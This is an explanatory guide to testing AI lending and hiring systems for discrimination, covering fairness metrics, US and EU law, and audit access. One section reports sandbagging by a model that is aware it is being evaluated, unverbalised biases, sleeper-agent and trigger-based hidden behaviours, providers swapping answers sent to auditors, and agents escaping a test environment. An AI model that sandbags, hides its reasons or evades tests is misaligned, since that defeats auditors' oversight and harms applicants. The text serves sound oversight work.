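# Testing AI systems for unexpected, deceptive and misaligned outputs that discriminate, and how testing keeps oversight credible

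## What discrimination testing looks for

Discrimination testing of AI systems checks whether software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a hospital bed produces different results for different groups of people, and why. Part of the method comes from studies done long before AI, in which researchers sent employers matched applications that differed only in the applicant's name. But an AI system may also write explanations for its decisions, may respond differently in a test than in ordinary use, and often runs on a company's own servers. Testers therefore have to ask whether the system treats real applicants the same way it behaves in the test.

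An invented example can explain most of the terms in this section. Larkfield, a mid-sized lender, pays a software company for a language model, which is a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and generates writing piece by piece. The model receives each loan application as a page of text with the applicant's name, address, income, debts and a short personal statement. It returns "approve" or "deny" and a paragraph of reasons. The software company is the provider because it builds the system, and Larkfield is the deployer because it uses the system to make decisions. Larkfield hires an outside firm, the auditor, to test the system, though a regulator or a university group could also be the auditor.

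Suppose that last quarter the system approved 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 450 of 1,000 Black applicants. The gap of 15 percentage points is a disparity, meaning a measured difference in outcomes or errors between groups, before any judgment on whether it is unfair or unlawful. The Black applicants that quarter may have carried more debt, which could help explain the gap. The auditor also can't assume in advance which group the system favors. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a large US online lender that had access to everything the lender's underwriting model used, found that the algorithm systematically benefited Black borrowers and men.

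Discrimination testing looks for disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when a model marks down a loan application because the applicant's name sounds Black. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. For example, a model might favour applicants of any race who have spent five years at one address. If Black applicants in the area rent more and move more often, this preference puts them at a disadvantage, and it is unjustified unless long residence predicts repayment.

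A proxy is a neutral feature that stands in for a protected one. Larkfield could delete race and names from every file, but the postcode would still reveal some of the same information. Élise Degrave, a professor of digital law, gave The Brussels Times a similar example. If an administration tells an algorithm to look for fraud in a poor neighbourhood first, the people there will face more inspections. Free text makes the problem worse because a personal statement can contain dozens of proxies that nobody entered in a database.

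These labels have legal consequences. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed disparate impact from the regulation on equal credit. A neutral criterion now breaches that regulation only if it works as a proxy that someone designed or applied with intent to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic. The Supreme Court still recognises disparate-impact claims in employment and housing, so the same address preference could be lawful under one statute and unlawful under another.

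### How the model arrives at "deny"

A language model refuses a loan by generating text piece by piece, not by running a line of code that refuses loans. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and converts the scores into probabilities. A separate step, the decoder, then picks one token, and the cycle repeats with that token added to the text.

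For a yes-or-no decision, two of those scores can be enough. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, had an open model judge synthetic mortgage applications and blocked every token except A for approve and B for deny. The higher score was the decision, and the distance between the two scores was the model's confidence in it. At the standard setting the probability of approval depends on that distance alone:

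P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

A distance of 4 gives a probability of about 98%, and a distance of 0.4 gives about 60%. If the decoder samples from these probabilities, the applicant at 0.4 gets the loan on about six runs out of ten and is refused on the rest, even though the file is the same each time.

A deployer can set the decoder to always pick the highest-scoring token, a setting engineers call a temperature of zero. This removes most of the randomness, but not all of it. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman, at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server was also handling other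 people's requests. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round, a different order gives a very slightly different sum.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of numerical noise has a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. This makes a small bias harder to detect, because it too would change decisions about borderline applicants. One approval and one refusal for two matched applications are therefore weak evidence of discrimination, and the auditor needs many pairs, often with several runs of each.

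### Unexpected, misaligned and deceptive outputs

An unexpected output shows a bias that nobody thought to check for. Auditors tend to start with a list of traits, such as race, sex and age, but the model may be responding to something that isn't on it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran an automated search across seven models and found biases related to Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, fair or not. At Larkfield, a shift towards formal prose might be harmless or a proxy for national origin, and auditors would have to find out which.

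A misaligned output serves an aim other than the deployer's. Larkfield wants loans that people repay. Suppose the provider tuned the model on ratings from loan officers, who gave the best marks to the recommendations they would have made themselves. The model would then produce decisions that loan officers like, including decisions that reflect their old prejudices, which nobody at Larkfield asked for. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how training on feedback can teach a model to optimise for the wrong thing. It sets out a range from ordinary error, through strategic rule-breaking, to lasting malign objectives, which no study has demonstrated in a deployed model. Most of the alarming cases come from staged experiments, but the effects are not always confined to them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How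 Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A deceptive output gives the overseer a false picture. Researchers often define deception by its effect. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. For oversight, the definition doesn't need to require that the sender benefits, since a misleading explanation misdirects Larkfield's auditor either way. It does need to require that the effect is systematic, because otherwise every wrong date would count as deception. An output can also be of more than one kind, as when a model refuses someone because of a preference nobody anticipated and then gives a different reason.

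### Where a false picture comes from

Sometimes a factor changes a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons, which is called an unverbalised bias. In one loan case that Arcuschin and colleagues report, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion flipped the decision, even though the finances were identical. The model treated the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem in one explanation and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other, and it didn't cite religion in either.

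A model that can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, may also behave differently when tested. Five hundred near-identical applications with names from a textbook list look like a test. CSIS describes an experiment by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo in which a model found a note saying that a high score in chemistry would prevent its deployment. The model then reasoned that it should answer only some of the questions correctly.

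Someone may also have trained the model to hide a behaviour, as researchers do to study the problem. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) cites AuditBench, for which researchers planted hidden behaviours through further training, and the "sleeper agent" experiments, in which trained-in deception persisted through later safety training. Planting a bias can take only a small change to the model. Tripathy and Buckmann gave a mortgage model a consistent racial bias by tuning fewer than 6,000 numbers in a single layer; the model they mainly used has about 12 billion. To hide such a bias, someone would also have to tie it to a trigger, such as a phrase that appears in real files but never in test files.

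The remaining possibility is that the provider alters the answers it sends to the auditor. The auditor submits one application and gets back the model's response to a different, safer one. The model itself may be working exactly as it does for everyone else. Analyzing these answers as evidence about the model won't help, because the auditor has not seen the model's real answers to the submitted applications.

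### Why intention can stay open

An auditor can show that a model omits reasons, or behaves differently under test, by comparing its outputs. To find omitted reasons, the auditor submits many pairs of applications that differ in one sentence, counts how often the decision flips, and checks whether the explanations mention that sentence. To find a change of behaviour, the auditor submits the same cases twice, once in a form that looks like a test and once as ordinary business. If the gap between groups is 2 points in the first run and 12 in the second, and noise can't account for the difference, the test understates the gap applicants face. Neither comparison requires a judgement about the model's intent. Arcuschin and colleagues make the same point about omitted reasons, which they say undermine oversight whether or not the concealment is deliberate.

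Showing intention is far harder. Shkolnikov imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and keep quiet, which looks like deceit even though both choices were random. A language model that samples its tokens can likewise produce a false statement by chance when the true one scored higher. Even where the false statement scored higher, the pattern may have come from the training text or the prompt. Asking the model afterwards why it refused a loan reveals little about its intention, because the question changes the text from which the model computes its answer, and the explanation may be a rationale constructed after the decision.

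*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with the old search for language in apes, sets a strict standard for deception: the system must privately hold an accurate picture while giving out a false one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that this is hard to show because a change of context easily alters what a language model appears to believe, and because models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Still, in some of Shkolnikov's experiments, what the recipient knew causally affected the model's preference for a misleading answer, which is direct evidence of a deceptive mechanism. Shkolnikov holds, however, that such evidence does not establish agency.

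Larkfield's auditor doesn't need to resolve this, because the relevant intention under the credit rule is that of whoever designed or applied the criterion. The Brussels Times points out that AI has no legal personality, and accountability lies with its developers, the organisations that deploy it and the people who rely on its results.

### What the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms for an auditor's access to a system. With black-box access, the auditor can only write inputs and look at outputs. With white-box access, the auditor has full access to the system, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the intermediate values the model computes for a given application), and can retrain it. Grey-box access falls between these and might include token probabilities.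 The paper adds outside-the-box access, which covers documentation, training data, source code and the provider's internal test results.

Auditors need only black-box access to compare approval rates and run matched pairs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for any audit, partly because it considers the results guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee holds only if auditors query the same system that handles applicants. Casper and colleagues also warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

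The mortgage study is the clearest example of what white-box access adds. Across 1,500 matched pairs, Tripathy and Buckmann found no difference in approvals between applicants with Black-associated and white-associated names. But inside the model, the two groups' representations moved further apart from layer to layer, and when the researchers added that difference back in at a sensitive layer, nearly all the decisions flipped, though mainly in one direction. This is evidence that the model is fragile, not that anybody lost a mortgage, because no applicant can alter a model this way. A more practical attack also showed this fragility. A second language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt and brought out significant bias against Black-associated names without an explicit request for biased outcomes.

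Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries and computing power helped more than access to a model's internals in estimating a gap between groups, but access to internals was decisive in catching a developer swapping answers. Both results come from small classifiers built for the experiment, and the ranking may not carry over to a large language model at a bank. Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective that a team with only query access did not.

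### From one audit to durable oversight

A single audit describes one system on one date. The provider will update the model, Larkfield's staff will rewrite the prompt, and the law may change. The credit rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, written argument in one challenge to it will run until January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced another challenge in October. Oversight is durable if it keeps detecting and correcting harm, and keeps public trust, as systems, operators and rules change.

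How much assurance an audit can give depends on its length as well as its access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of the leading AI companies, assigns limited assurance to audits that last a few weeks with query access. It reserves high assurance for audits that last several years, with white-box access and the authority to examine any area of concern. Even these conditions may not be enough. *Loss of Oversight* cautions that white-box methods are not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere, and that future systems may store their memories in forms that people find harder to read than text.

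These difficulties determine the order of work. Before seeing any results, Larkfield's auditor decides which outcome to measure, which groups to compare and how large a gap would count as a problem. Setting this standard afterwards would make it too easy to choose one that the system passes. The auditor next measures disparities in real decisions, then uses controlled cases to find their causes, including ones nobody anticipated. Before anyone relies on a clean result, the auditor checks for concealment by the model or the provider. The auditor repeats the tests after deployment and after every change. The report has to state the auditor's access and methods because, as Casper and colleagues argue, nobody can properly interpret the findings without that information.

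## Choosing the outcome, the groups and the legal standard

Larkfield hopes people will repay, but a model has to be trained and tested on a recorded outcome, such as whether past borrowers missed a payment within two years. Someone at the lender or the software company picks that outcome, usually long before an auditor arrives, and the choice can determine which groups do well.

### What the system predicts

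The best-known example is a commercial algorithm, examined by researchers in 2019, that US health systems used to find patients who should get extra care. It ranked patients by their predicted future costs, as a stand-in for medical need. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, explain that this failed because the US had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

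Two patients could have equally severe diabetes and heart disease but very different medical bills. One sees a specialist every month and costs $12,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work, skips most appointments and costs $5,000. A model that predicts both bills to the dollar ranks the first patient far above the second, even though they are equally sick. An auditor who compared predicted bills with actual bills for each race would find nothing wrong. To find the fault, the auditor has to take patients with the same score and compare them on a second measure of need, such as how many chronic conditions they have.

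The same check also works if Larkfield's provider tuned the model on loan officers' ratings. The auditor can compare borrowers to whom the model gave similar scores and see whether one group repaid more often. If it did, that group had to meet a higher standard to get the same score. The check can't cover applicants Larkfield rejected, because it only learns whether people repay if it approved their loans.

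Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude more broadly that an audit that begins after an institution has fixed the objective may certify an unequal policy and lend it technical authority. They call this "bias laundering", though they don't mean that auditors hide anything on purpose. They want every consequential audit to establish who chose the objective, what the alternatives were, who controls the data and the model, who gains, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. Some of this is a lot to ask of an auditor whom the deployer pays. A testing firm has no special standing to tell a lender or a welfare office whether to automate at all, and statistics can't settle that question. Ragnedda and Ruiu would put the questions into existing impact assessments and procurement reviews, which seems a better place for most of them. But any auditor can ask the deployer to name the stand-in and justify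 it in writing. This takes almost no effort, and it would have made the gap between cost and need hard to overlook.

### Which groups to compare

The law supplies a starting list of groups to test. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) lists the characteristics that US federal employment law protects: race, colour, national origin, sex, religion, disability, genetic information, and age (40 and over). The credit statute's separate list includes marital status and income from public assistance.

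Majority groups belong in the comparison too. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the US Supreme Court rejected the extra burden that some lower courts had placed on majority-group plaintiffs in disparate-treatment cases. Algorithms can also favour minority groups, and the lending audit described earlier found one that favoured Black borrowers. The auditor therefore compares each group with whichever group has the highest selection rate.

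Testing one characteristic at a time can hide a gap between groups. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job, and a screening tool shortlists 30 Black women, 60 Black men, 60 white women and 30 white men. The tool has shortlisted 90 of the 200 applicants of each race, or 45%, and the same share of each sex. A test by race alone or by sex alone would therefore show no difference, even though Black women and white men were half as likely to be shortlisted as Black men and white women.

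Splitting the data further leaves fewer people in each group. Five racial groups, two sexes and two age bands make 20 cells, and some of them may contain only a dozen people, too few to tell bias from chance. An auditor who tries every split is also likely to find a large gap somewhere by chance. It's better to name the main comparisons in advance and label anything found later as a lead to follow up.

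### Why the fairness criteria conflict

With the outcome and groups fixed, the auditor needs a definition of equal treatment. Three are in common use:

- Equal selection rates: the system approves the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group (the true-positive rate), and so do people who would default (the false-positive rate).
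- Equal precision: among the people the system approves, the same share of each group goes on to repay.

All of them sound reasonable, but a system usually can't satisfy them all at once. Suppose Larkfield knew which applicants would repay. The base rate, meaning the share who would repay, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The model has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups, so its error rates are equal.

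| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Approved and would repay | 400 | 160 |
| Approved and would default | 100 | 160 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% |

Group B has a lower selection rate because it contains fewer people who would repay. It has lower precision because it contains more people who would default, and the model wrongly approves a fifth of them. Two formulas show that this isn't an accident of the numbers. Writing TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates:

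selection rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × base rate

precision / (1 − precision) = (TPR / FPR) × base rate / (1 − base rate)

When two groups have equal error rates but different base rates, the first formula gives equal selection rates only if TPR equals FPR, meaning the model is no better than chance. The second gives equal precision only if the model makes no false approvals (or approves nobody who would repay). Here TPR / FPR is 4, so the second formula gives odds of 4 × 1 = 4 for group A, or 80% precision, and 4 × 0.25 = 1 for group B, or 50%.

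Larkfield could make the model meet one of the other criteria, but each involves a tradeoff. To approve half of group B, it would have to approve 500 people. Only 200 people in the group would repay, so precision couldn't exceed 40% and at least 300 borrowers would default. To raise group B's precision to 80% while still approving the same 160 good borrowers, the model would have to cut its false approvals from 160 to 40. That would lower group B's selection rate to 20% and widen the gap in approvals.

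The choice depends on which mistake does the most harm. A lender that wrongly refuses a good borrower harms that person, so the true-positive rate matters most. A system that flags people for fraud investigation harms the innocent people it flags, so the auditor should look first at how often it flags innocent people in each group. Precision matters when a human reads the score, because a caseworker will be misled if the label "high risk" is correct 80% of the time for one group and 50% for another.

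Error rates and precision both depend on the recorded outcome being accurate. If the record is skewed, as health spending was, a system can have equal error rates measured against it and still treat people unequally. Selection rates don't depend on that record, which is a good reason to report them even when the auditor has chosen another criterion. In *The Future of Disparate Impact*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, VerBruggen (2026) opposes letting plaintiffs bring their own novel tests to court, because passing one alleged test for bias can mean failing another.

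### The four-fifths rule

The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group. In the table it is 32% divided by 50%, or 0.64. Larkfield's actual approval rates last quarter, 45% and 60%, give a ratio of 0.75.

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, also called disparate impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces US job-discrimination law, adopted with three other federal bodies in 1978. It is a rule of thumb for employment, so a ratio of 0.75 doesn't make Larkfield's lending unlawful. Even in hiring, a ratio of 0.85 wouldn't prove that Larkfield had complied with the law. Courts also look at significance tests, which estimate how easily chance could produce the gap. If an employer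 selects five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio is 0.60, but the difference is only two people and could easily be due to chance.

The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. If a system approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, which is close to parity. But the system refuses 2% of the first group and 4% of the second, so the second group is refused twice as often. When nearly everyone is approved, the auditor should report both ratios.

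The 80% rule may soon lose its official status. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, the EEOC sent the White House's regulatory reviewers a final rule on 16 October 2026 that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines. The agency's agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. Existing obligations generally stand until the final rule takes effect. After that, courts may still find the guidelines' principles persuasive, and the 80% figure will probably keep appearing in vendors' audit reports for a while.

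Larkfield's auditor might therefore write a plan like this before opening the data. The outcome is the model's answer on a complete application. The groups are race, sex and the combinations of the two. The main criterion is the approval rate among people who would repay. The auditor will estimate this rate from past borrowers and will also report impact ratios. Any gap between groups above 5 percentage points triggers a search for the cause. The 5-point threshold is a judgment, and another lender could justify using 3 points.

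### What US employment law requires

If Larkfield also uses a vendor's tool to shortlist people for its call centre, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies. Unlike the revised credit rule, Title VII still covers disparate impact.

The doctrine dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without it. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute, and a claim now goes through three steps.

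1. The complaining party shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the complaining party can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

At the call centre, a rejected applicant would first have to show that the screening tool caused the gap, rather than the recruiters who interviewed the shortlist, so an auditor should measure each stage separately. Larkfield would then have to show that the tool's scores relate to job performance, perhaps with evidence that high scorers resolve more calls. The applicant might reply that the tool predicts just as well without commuting distance, and that removing this input would narrow the gap.

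In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel tried to narrow every step of the disparate-impact test. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), advised the EEOC that its guidelines were unconstitutional because they allowed liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. On this reading, disparate impact is only a way to expose practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. Under the opinion, plaintiffs must prove causation robustly, starting with the complaint. Employers need only show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumptively job-related. The alternative in the third step must match the original on both cost and effectiveness, and the employer wins if that is reasonably debatable.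 The office did not address age discrimination, and it accepts that statistics can still help to prove a pattern of intentional discrimination.

The opinion is not a court ruling, and National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026) describes it as binding only on the EEOC, which asked for it. The EEOC will not bring disparate-impact cases under its present chair, but private plaintiffs and state agencies still can. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion could complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

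Correcting a gap carries different legal risks from measuring it. The Office of Legal Counsel treats even a neutral-looking change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. An employer that replaces a criterion after an audit should therefore record why the new one measures ability to do the job at least as well. Giving one race extra points to raise the ratio to 0.80 is much worse, because it is disparate treatment on its face.

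### The dispute over disparate impact

Critics of the doctrine argue that almost every job requirement affects some group unequally, so almost every employer could be sued, and the safest defence is to hire by group quotas. The Office of Legal Counsel's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam, saw that white firefighters had done better, and threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that throwing them out was unlawful discrimination. Critics conclude that the law forced employers to focus on race, which it was meant to prevent.

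Critics also complain about the cost of defending a test. The office counts between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements in the guidelines, depending on the type of study an employer uses to show that its test predicts performance. A large bank can afford this documentation, but a firm with 30 employees will probably drop the test and go back to unstructured interviews, which could be more biased.

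Defenders of disparate-impact doctrine can answer that it has never required equal outcomes. An employer can keep a job-related test, and Title VII expressly disclaims any duty to give preferential treatment because of a statistical imbalance. *Ricci* also partly supports them. New Haven lost because it had no strong basis for believing that keeping the exam would make it liable, which suggests that the city had misjudged its legal risk. Without the doctrine, an applicant shut out by a useless requirement would have to prove that whoever adopted it intended to discriminate.

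That last argument is much stronger when the decision-maker is a model, because a system can learn from old hiring data that the firm's successful employees tended to be young men without anyone intending it. A good test of the competing standards is a hypothetical hiring tool with the same flaw as the health-cost algorithm, such as one that ranks people by past salary as a stand-in for skill. Past salary is a rational, convenient measure, so the employer would probably pass the Justice Department's version of the second step, even though the tool would mark down anyone whom earlier employers had underpaid. The applicant could then win only at the third step, by proving that there is an alternative that isn't even arguably worse or more expensive.

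VerBruggen, who supports the June opinion, accepts that algorithms can have biases that don't fit the idea of intentional discrimination, and would add a specific rule for them. Someone challenging an algorithm would have to show that it relies on factors with no reasonable relationship to the job, or that it warps a job-related factor into a proxy for a protected characteristic. A correlation with race would not be enough. VerBruggen's main example is a tool that gives oddly low scores to degrees from historically black colleges, compared with degrees from other colleges of similar quality and selectivity. The employer could still defend the scores, for instance by showing that those colleges are weak in subjects that matter for the job. Employers would have to use systems they can explain, and would get some protection from liability if they audited them in advance.

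This rule is attractive to testers because it turns a vague accusation into a comparison they can run. They can submit two equivalent qualifications that signal different groups and see whether the scores differ. But the rule may not catch enough discrimination. A tool that ranks by past salary relies on a factor somewhat related to the job, and a court might see no warping in it. The rule also depends on knowing which factors a system uses, and a language model's stated reasons can omit the one that changed its decision. VerBruggen admits that explainable systems would be somewhat less efficient and accurate, but a plausible, false explanation would be a bigger problem.

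Proxies are an area of partial agreement. National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* quotes the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, as saying in October that Title VII still forbids requirements that are "proxies for intentional discrimination". The disagreement is over unintended proxies, which are the kind a model is most likely to find.

### State laws

Several states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions in ways that subject people to discrimination, including disparate impact, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. According to Legal 500, the law covers employers with as few as one employee in the state and requires them to give notice that they are using AI. A further amendment, effective 1 June 2027, adds disparate impact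 to the state's employment law more broadly.

Under Connecticut's law, which took effect on 1 October 2026, employers must disclose automated tools that materially influence a decision, take reasonable measures to find and reduce bias, and keep records sufficient to show that the tool did not discriminate. They can't use their reliance on the software as a defence. Under California's regulations, evidence of anti-bias testing is relevant to an employer's defence, as are the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of that testing. A two-year-old vendor certificate for an earlier version of the tool would be weak at least on recency.

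Colorado passed a broader act in 2024 to require developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Legislators later postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. The 2024 wording may no longer be current, so anyone operating there would need to check the statute before relying on it. New Jersey has adopted disparate-impact rules that cover automated hiring tools, and New York City requires bias audits of some such tools. Fourteen state attorneys general have jointly affirmed in guidance that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable. A December 2025 executive order asserts federal power to override state AI rules, and its effect on these laws is still uncertain.

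### When a vendor builds the tool

Most employers don't build their own screening software, which raises the question of whether the provider is also liable for it. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, sued Workday in 2023 over software that hundreds of employers use to screen candidates. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to proceed. The central point, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), is that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers under Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination (JD Supra, *OFCCP Week In Review*, 2024), so the federal case depends on disparate impact, the doctrine that the Justice Department now wants to limit.

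A ruling on 22 June 2026 went further under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that Workday can be directly liable there for its own part in screening people for its customers, whether or not those customers are liable. The judge also let one plaintiff argue that the tools infer illness from proxies such as gaps for medical leave. Leaving a group out at the start can cause problems in a lawsuit as well as in an audit. The judge dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the earlier race claims had covered only Black applicants and the plaintiff hadn't asked permission to add a new one.

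The age claims depend on whether the federal age statute protects job applicants from disparate impact. Workday argued that it does not, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Judge Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Workday and the plaintiffs now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. Lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explain that the plaintiffs say Workday used the same screening architecture across its customers, so a court can decide for all applicants at once whether it produces unequal results. *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that Workday replied on 10 November that the applicants can't show it used the tools against them in the same way. A Reuters story on Boursorama, *Workday affirme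 que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim and that the hearing on a class action is due in March. Workday says its products consider only job qualifications and that it tests them rigorously for bias. No court has yet decided whether the products discriminate.

An auditor, like the judge, has to ask whether every customer runs the same model with the same settings. If so, one good test may cover them all. If each employer sets its own requirements and cut-off scores, the vendor's clean result is weak evidence about Larkfield's call centre, and Larkfield has to test the tool with its own settings.

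### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before sale against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. Providers must also examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The Act doesn't name a fairness criterion or set an equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so providers still have to make the choices described above.

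The EU AI Act requires some deployers, including public bodies and lenders that assess creditworthiness, to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. It covers the context of use, the people affected, the risks, and the arrangements for redress. Ragnedda and Ruiu object that the Act encourages the participation of affected groups only "where appropriate".

These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, whether or not technical standards are ready. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act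 covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules apply to systems for public authorities. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in 2026 could therefore stay outside these duties for years. Discrimination law would still apply to it, since the EU's equality directives already prohibit indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

To calculate an impact ratio by ethnic origin, testers must know or estimate people's ethnic origin. EU data-protection law tightly restricts the use of such data, along with data on health, religion and sexual orientation. The 2024 Act made an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the exception now covers providers and deployers of AI systems generally, if the processing is strictly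 necessary. The original exception applied only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It also required providers to limit access tightly and delete the data once the bias was corrected. A deployer that wants to use the wider exception should expect to justify the same points before collecting any data.

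## Measuring disparities in real decisions

Once the plan is written, Larkfield's auditor examines the records of decisions the system has already made. If the logs are complete and genuine, they show how the system treated real applicants, which no staged test can do. The auditor defines what counts as one decision, identifies each applicant's group, computes selection rates, checks whether chance could explain the gaps, adjusts for the number of gaps tested, and reports how uncertain the results are. The first two steps cause much of the trouble, though they sound simple.

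### What counts as one decision

For a lender, the natural unit of analysis is one complete application answered by one version of the system. If Larkfield rewrote the prompt in February, the records from before and after come from two different systems, and a combined approval rate would not be accurate for either. If someone applied four times, a standard significance test would treat the four records as independent evidence even though they reflect the same person's finances. The simplest fix is to keep only each person's first application. If loan officers can overrule the model, the auditor needs both the model's answer and the final decision, because the officers may be correcting a bias in the model or adding their own.

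In hiring, the unit is usually an application to one job, since that is where applicants compete.

Some tools return a score instead of a yes or no. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of certain hiring tools, has auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply and 50 from each score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to one group. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0, but an employer who interviews only the top 20 will see nobody from the other group. The auditor should use the same cut-off as the deployer.

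### Selection rates and the z-test

Assume for now that the records include everyone's race. The auditor divides the number selected by the number who applied, for each group, and then asks how easily chance could have produced the gap. The usual tool is the two-sample proportion z-test. Write s₁ and s₂ for the higher and lower selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ for the number of applicants in each group:

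p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

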